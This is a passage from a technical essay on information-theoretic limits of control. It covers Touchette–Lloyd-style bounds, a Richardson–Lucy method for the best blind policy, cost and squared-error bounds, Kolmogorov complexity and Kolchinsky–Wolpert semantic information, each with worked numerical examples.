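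The post finds L* by a method that starts with all actions equally frequent and updates each frequency q(c):

new q(c) = q(c) · Σ p(x) Σ G(y) p(y|x,c) / p_q(y|x)

Here p_q(y|x) is the chance of outcome y in state x under the current mixture of actions. The multiplier is above 1 for actions that make the desired outcomes more likely than the current mixture does, so those actions become more frequent. After n updates, the loss is within log₂(number of actions)/n bits of L*. This requires the goal to be "fair", meaning that in every state, each desired outcome is possible under some action. The method is the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, which is better known for sharpening blurred images.

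In the umbrella example, one update is enough. The three actions start with a probability of one third each, and the update raises the two ways of going out to one half each and lowers staying at home to zero.

The post's larger example is a service with six possible faults and five repairs, where the goal is to restore the service. In this version, with round numbers, each repair fixes some faults and leaves the others as they are:

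| Fault | Probability | Repairs that fix it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.40 | C, D |
| 3 | 0.05 | B, E |
| 4 | 0.05 | D, E |
| 5 | 0.05 | E |
| 6 | 0.05 | E |

The entropy bound doesn't tell us how much a technician must know about a fault to always choose a repair that works. The fault has 1.92 bits of entropy, and she removes all of it. Repair E turns four of the faults into the same restored service, so if the fault is equally likely to be any of those four, the repair removes 2 bits without any information about which one occurred. The certified information is therefore 1.92 − 2 = −0.08 bits, which is again below zero. The four faults that set the 2-bit baseline occur on only a fifth of occasions.

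Under the new measure, choosing among the repairs at random has a loss of 1.42 bits. The multipliers are 1 for A and C, 1.125 for B and D, and 0.75 for E. The loss exceeds L* by at most log₂ of the largest multiplier, which is 0.17 bits here, so we know before making any updates that L* is at least 1.25 bits. Repeating the update brings B and D to about 44% each and E to about 12%, with a loss of 1.34 bits.

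The technician must therefore have at least 1.34 bits of information about the fault. Exactly that much is enough for her to always choose a repair that works, if she picks at random among the repairs that fix the current fault, in proportion to their frequencies in the best blind policy.

### Average scores

Copying Touchette and Lloyd's theorem for expected utility gives an empty result, even though expected utility might seem a more natural measure than divergence from a goal distribution, since most goals in everyday life and economics are about doing well on average. As the password example showed, the result is empty because the comparison allows the best blind policy the most favourable starting state. A comment under *Proof Explained* shows where the information disappears from the formula.

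The comment represents preferences by a distribution M that gives more probability to better states, and replaces entropy with cross-entropy:

H_M(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ M(x)

Lowering H_M is the same as raising an average score. In the original proof, the information term is H(X) − H(X|C), which is positive because knowing C lowers the entropy on average. But H_M is just an average of fixed numbers. Sorting the starting states by the controller's action and then averaging over the groups gives the same figure as before, so H_M(X) − H_M(X|C) is always zero. What remains of the theorem is

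fall in H_M ≤ largest fall achievable blindly from any start

Blurring gives a better result because it keeps the actual starting distribution. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality limits how much two distributions can differ in the probability of any event, given their KL divergence. Applied to the outcomes of the original and blurred policies, it gives

average score gained ≤ √(I(X;C)·ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59·√I(X;C)

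The same limit applies to the gain over the best blind policy from the same start, since that policy does at least as well as the blurred one. The umbrella agent that is right on 60% of days has 0.029 bits and gains 10 percentage points over a coin toss, almost exactly the limit. The bound on what information adds to expected utility is therefore useful, but it grows with the square root of the information, so the first hundredth of a bit can add far more than the last.

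### Costs of control

Control engineers usually score a controller with a cost function, such as the average squared distance from a target. Bania credits Delvenne and Sandberg with suggesting in 2013 how to extend Touchette and Lloyd's result to more general cost functions. He also proves several bounds of his own.

The most general bound limits how far a strategy can reduce the cost below the best open-loop cost. The limit is a function ρ of the strategy's information, which he defines as the largest saving that any strategy with no more than that amount of information achieves. This makes the bound true almost by definition, and we must already know the best strategies to find out how much information a given saving requires.

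Bania also proves that the saving is at most a constant times the information, provided that information grows at least in proportion to a strategy's distance from the open-loop strategies. He considers this condition "quite natural and not very restrictive", but it excludes more than that suggests. An agent that checks the weather on one day in fifty and tosses a coin on the others is right on 51% of days. If it checks half as often, its gain over the coin toss halves, but its information falls to a quarter. The ratio of gain to information therefore grows without limit as checks become rarer. No constant works for all such agents, so the condition must rule them out.

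His bound for squared distance is more informative. Suppose a weight's displacement x follows a bell curve with variance s_x, a sensor adds noise with variance s_v, and the controller moves the weight by u. The best blind choice is to leave it alone, at a cost of s_x. In this example, with I in bits, the cost of any strategy satisfies

cost ≥ s_x · 4^(−I)

Each bit of information can at best cut the mean squared distance from the target to a quarter, which halves the typical distance. If s_x = 3 and s_v = 1, the sensor provides 1 bit. The best controller moves the weight back by three quarters of the reading, which lowers the mean squared distance from 3 to 0.75 and attains the bound. A controller that moves it back by the full reading has the same information but only lowers the mean squared distance to 1, because it treats the sensor's noise as displacement.

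The simple form holds because a shift never changes entropy. For other systems the bound can fail, because it rests on Bania's same-start baseline.

Fluid engineers face a harder version of the problem, because turbulence is chaotic and takes a very large number of variables to describe. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, treat a sensor and actuator together as a device that reduces the unknown information about the state to be controlled. They define open-loop, closed-loop and optimal control by the information shared among the sensors, actuators and controlled variable, and apply the definitions to reducing drag in a flow along a wall.

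They start from the premise that a deterministic system with no outside influence can conserve or lose entropy but never gain it. This holds if the present description of the system determines the next one, but a chaotic system described on a coarse grid can gain entropy, as the logistic map does.

### Information in single states

Everything so far has involved probabilities, but a single string of digits can also be orderly or disorderly. Its Kolmogorov complexity K is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits. Two strings share information to the extent that knowing one shortens the program for the other.

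An action can probably lower a state's complexity by more than the best reduction from an unrelated action plus the information that the action and state share. Another comment under *Proof Explained* sketches a likely example, though the commenter had not worked out all the details. Suppose the dynamics leave every state unchanged, except that one special action turns one special state into a string of zeros. The special state has a complexity of 1,000 bits and shares 10 bits with the special action. Unrelated actions never lower the complexity, so the baseline is 0 and the limit would be 10 bits, but the special action removes nearly 1,000.

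It isn't clear how much this proves. A rule that singles out one state must contain a description of that state, so a short program that is given the rule can print the state. If we measure complexity relative to the dynamics, the state was never very complex, and the action can remove little complexity. The hoped-for bound is probably false in its plain form, but a version that takes the dynamics as given may hold.

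### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert take the goal from the system itself, calling information semantic if the system needs it to keep existing. They measure continued existence by how low the system's entropy remains. To test whether the system needs the information, they scramble the initial correlation between the system and its environment. This leaves the separate probabilities for the system and the environment unchanged, much as blurring leaves the frequency of each action unchanged.

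Suppose an animal remembers which of four trees has fruit (2 bits of information) and what colour the sky was at dawn (1 bit). It survives only if it goes to the right tree. If it dies, its matter ends up in any of 1,024 arrangements instead of one. Scrambling its memory of the tree cuts its chance of survival to a quarter and raises its later entropy by about 8.3 bits. Scrambling its memory of the sky changes neither. The animal therefore has 3 bits of information about its surroundings, of which 2 are semantic.

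The damage from scrambling can be much larger than the information lost, as in the same-start comparison with entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore distinguish the two. They define the amount of semantic information as the least information a scrambled system can retain without losing any viability, their term for the ability to go on existing.

Scrambling a system's information at the start hardly affects it if it keeps measuring its surroundings. A thermostat, for example, corrects a false reading within seconds. The measure therefore also has a version for information that a system acquires as it runs. But even constant scrambling would not harm the thermostat, which would stay in good condition while the room became too hot or too cold. Its information is semantic only if we define the system to include something that depends on the temperature, such as a house whose pipes might freeze.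 The measure suits organisms, which control their surroundings in order to survive, much better than it suits machines that control things for someone else.

### Three dials and a password

We can compare the measures using three ways of bringing the four-position dial to 0 when all four positions are equally likely at the start. The dial settles there by itself, someone enters the nine fixed presses, or a controller reads the position and turns the dial back by that amount. The last column shows a fourth case, the controller that reads a 50-bit password and clears the million-bit register. The score is 1 if the dial is at 0 or the register is clear, and 0 otherwise.

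| Measure | Dial settles by itself | Nine fixed presses | Controller reads the dial | Controller reads the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reduction (bits) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss avoided, compared with the blurred policy (bits) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| Score gained over the best blind policy, same start | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | almost 1 |
| Improvement in score beyond the best blind improvement from any start | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
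| Semantic information (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goal-based measure improves most on extra reduction in the password column. The blurred controller enters every password equally often and clears the register once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, a loss of 50 bits. The controller that reads the password has no loss, so the bound certifies all 50 bits it read. The entries for semantic information are zero on the assumption that neither controller's survival depends on the dial or the register.

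The nine presses score no higher than the self-settling dial on any measure. Blurring removes any dependence of the action on the state, so it leaves a plan that doesn't depend on the state unchanged. The person entering the presses has a goal, unlike the dial, but that doesn't affect the scores.

Like extra reduction, the measure in the second row depends on what we count as the controller. If we describe the self-settling dial as having a controller that always reads its position and turns it back, blurring that imaginary controller's reading would lose 2 bits. To rule out that description, we again need an experiment that cuts the sensor link.
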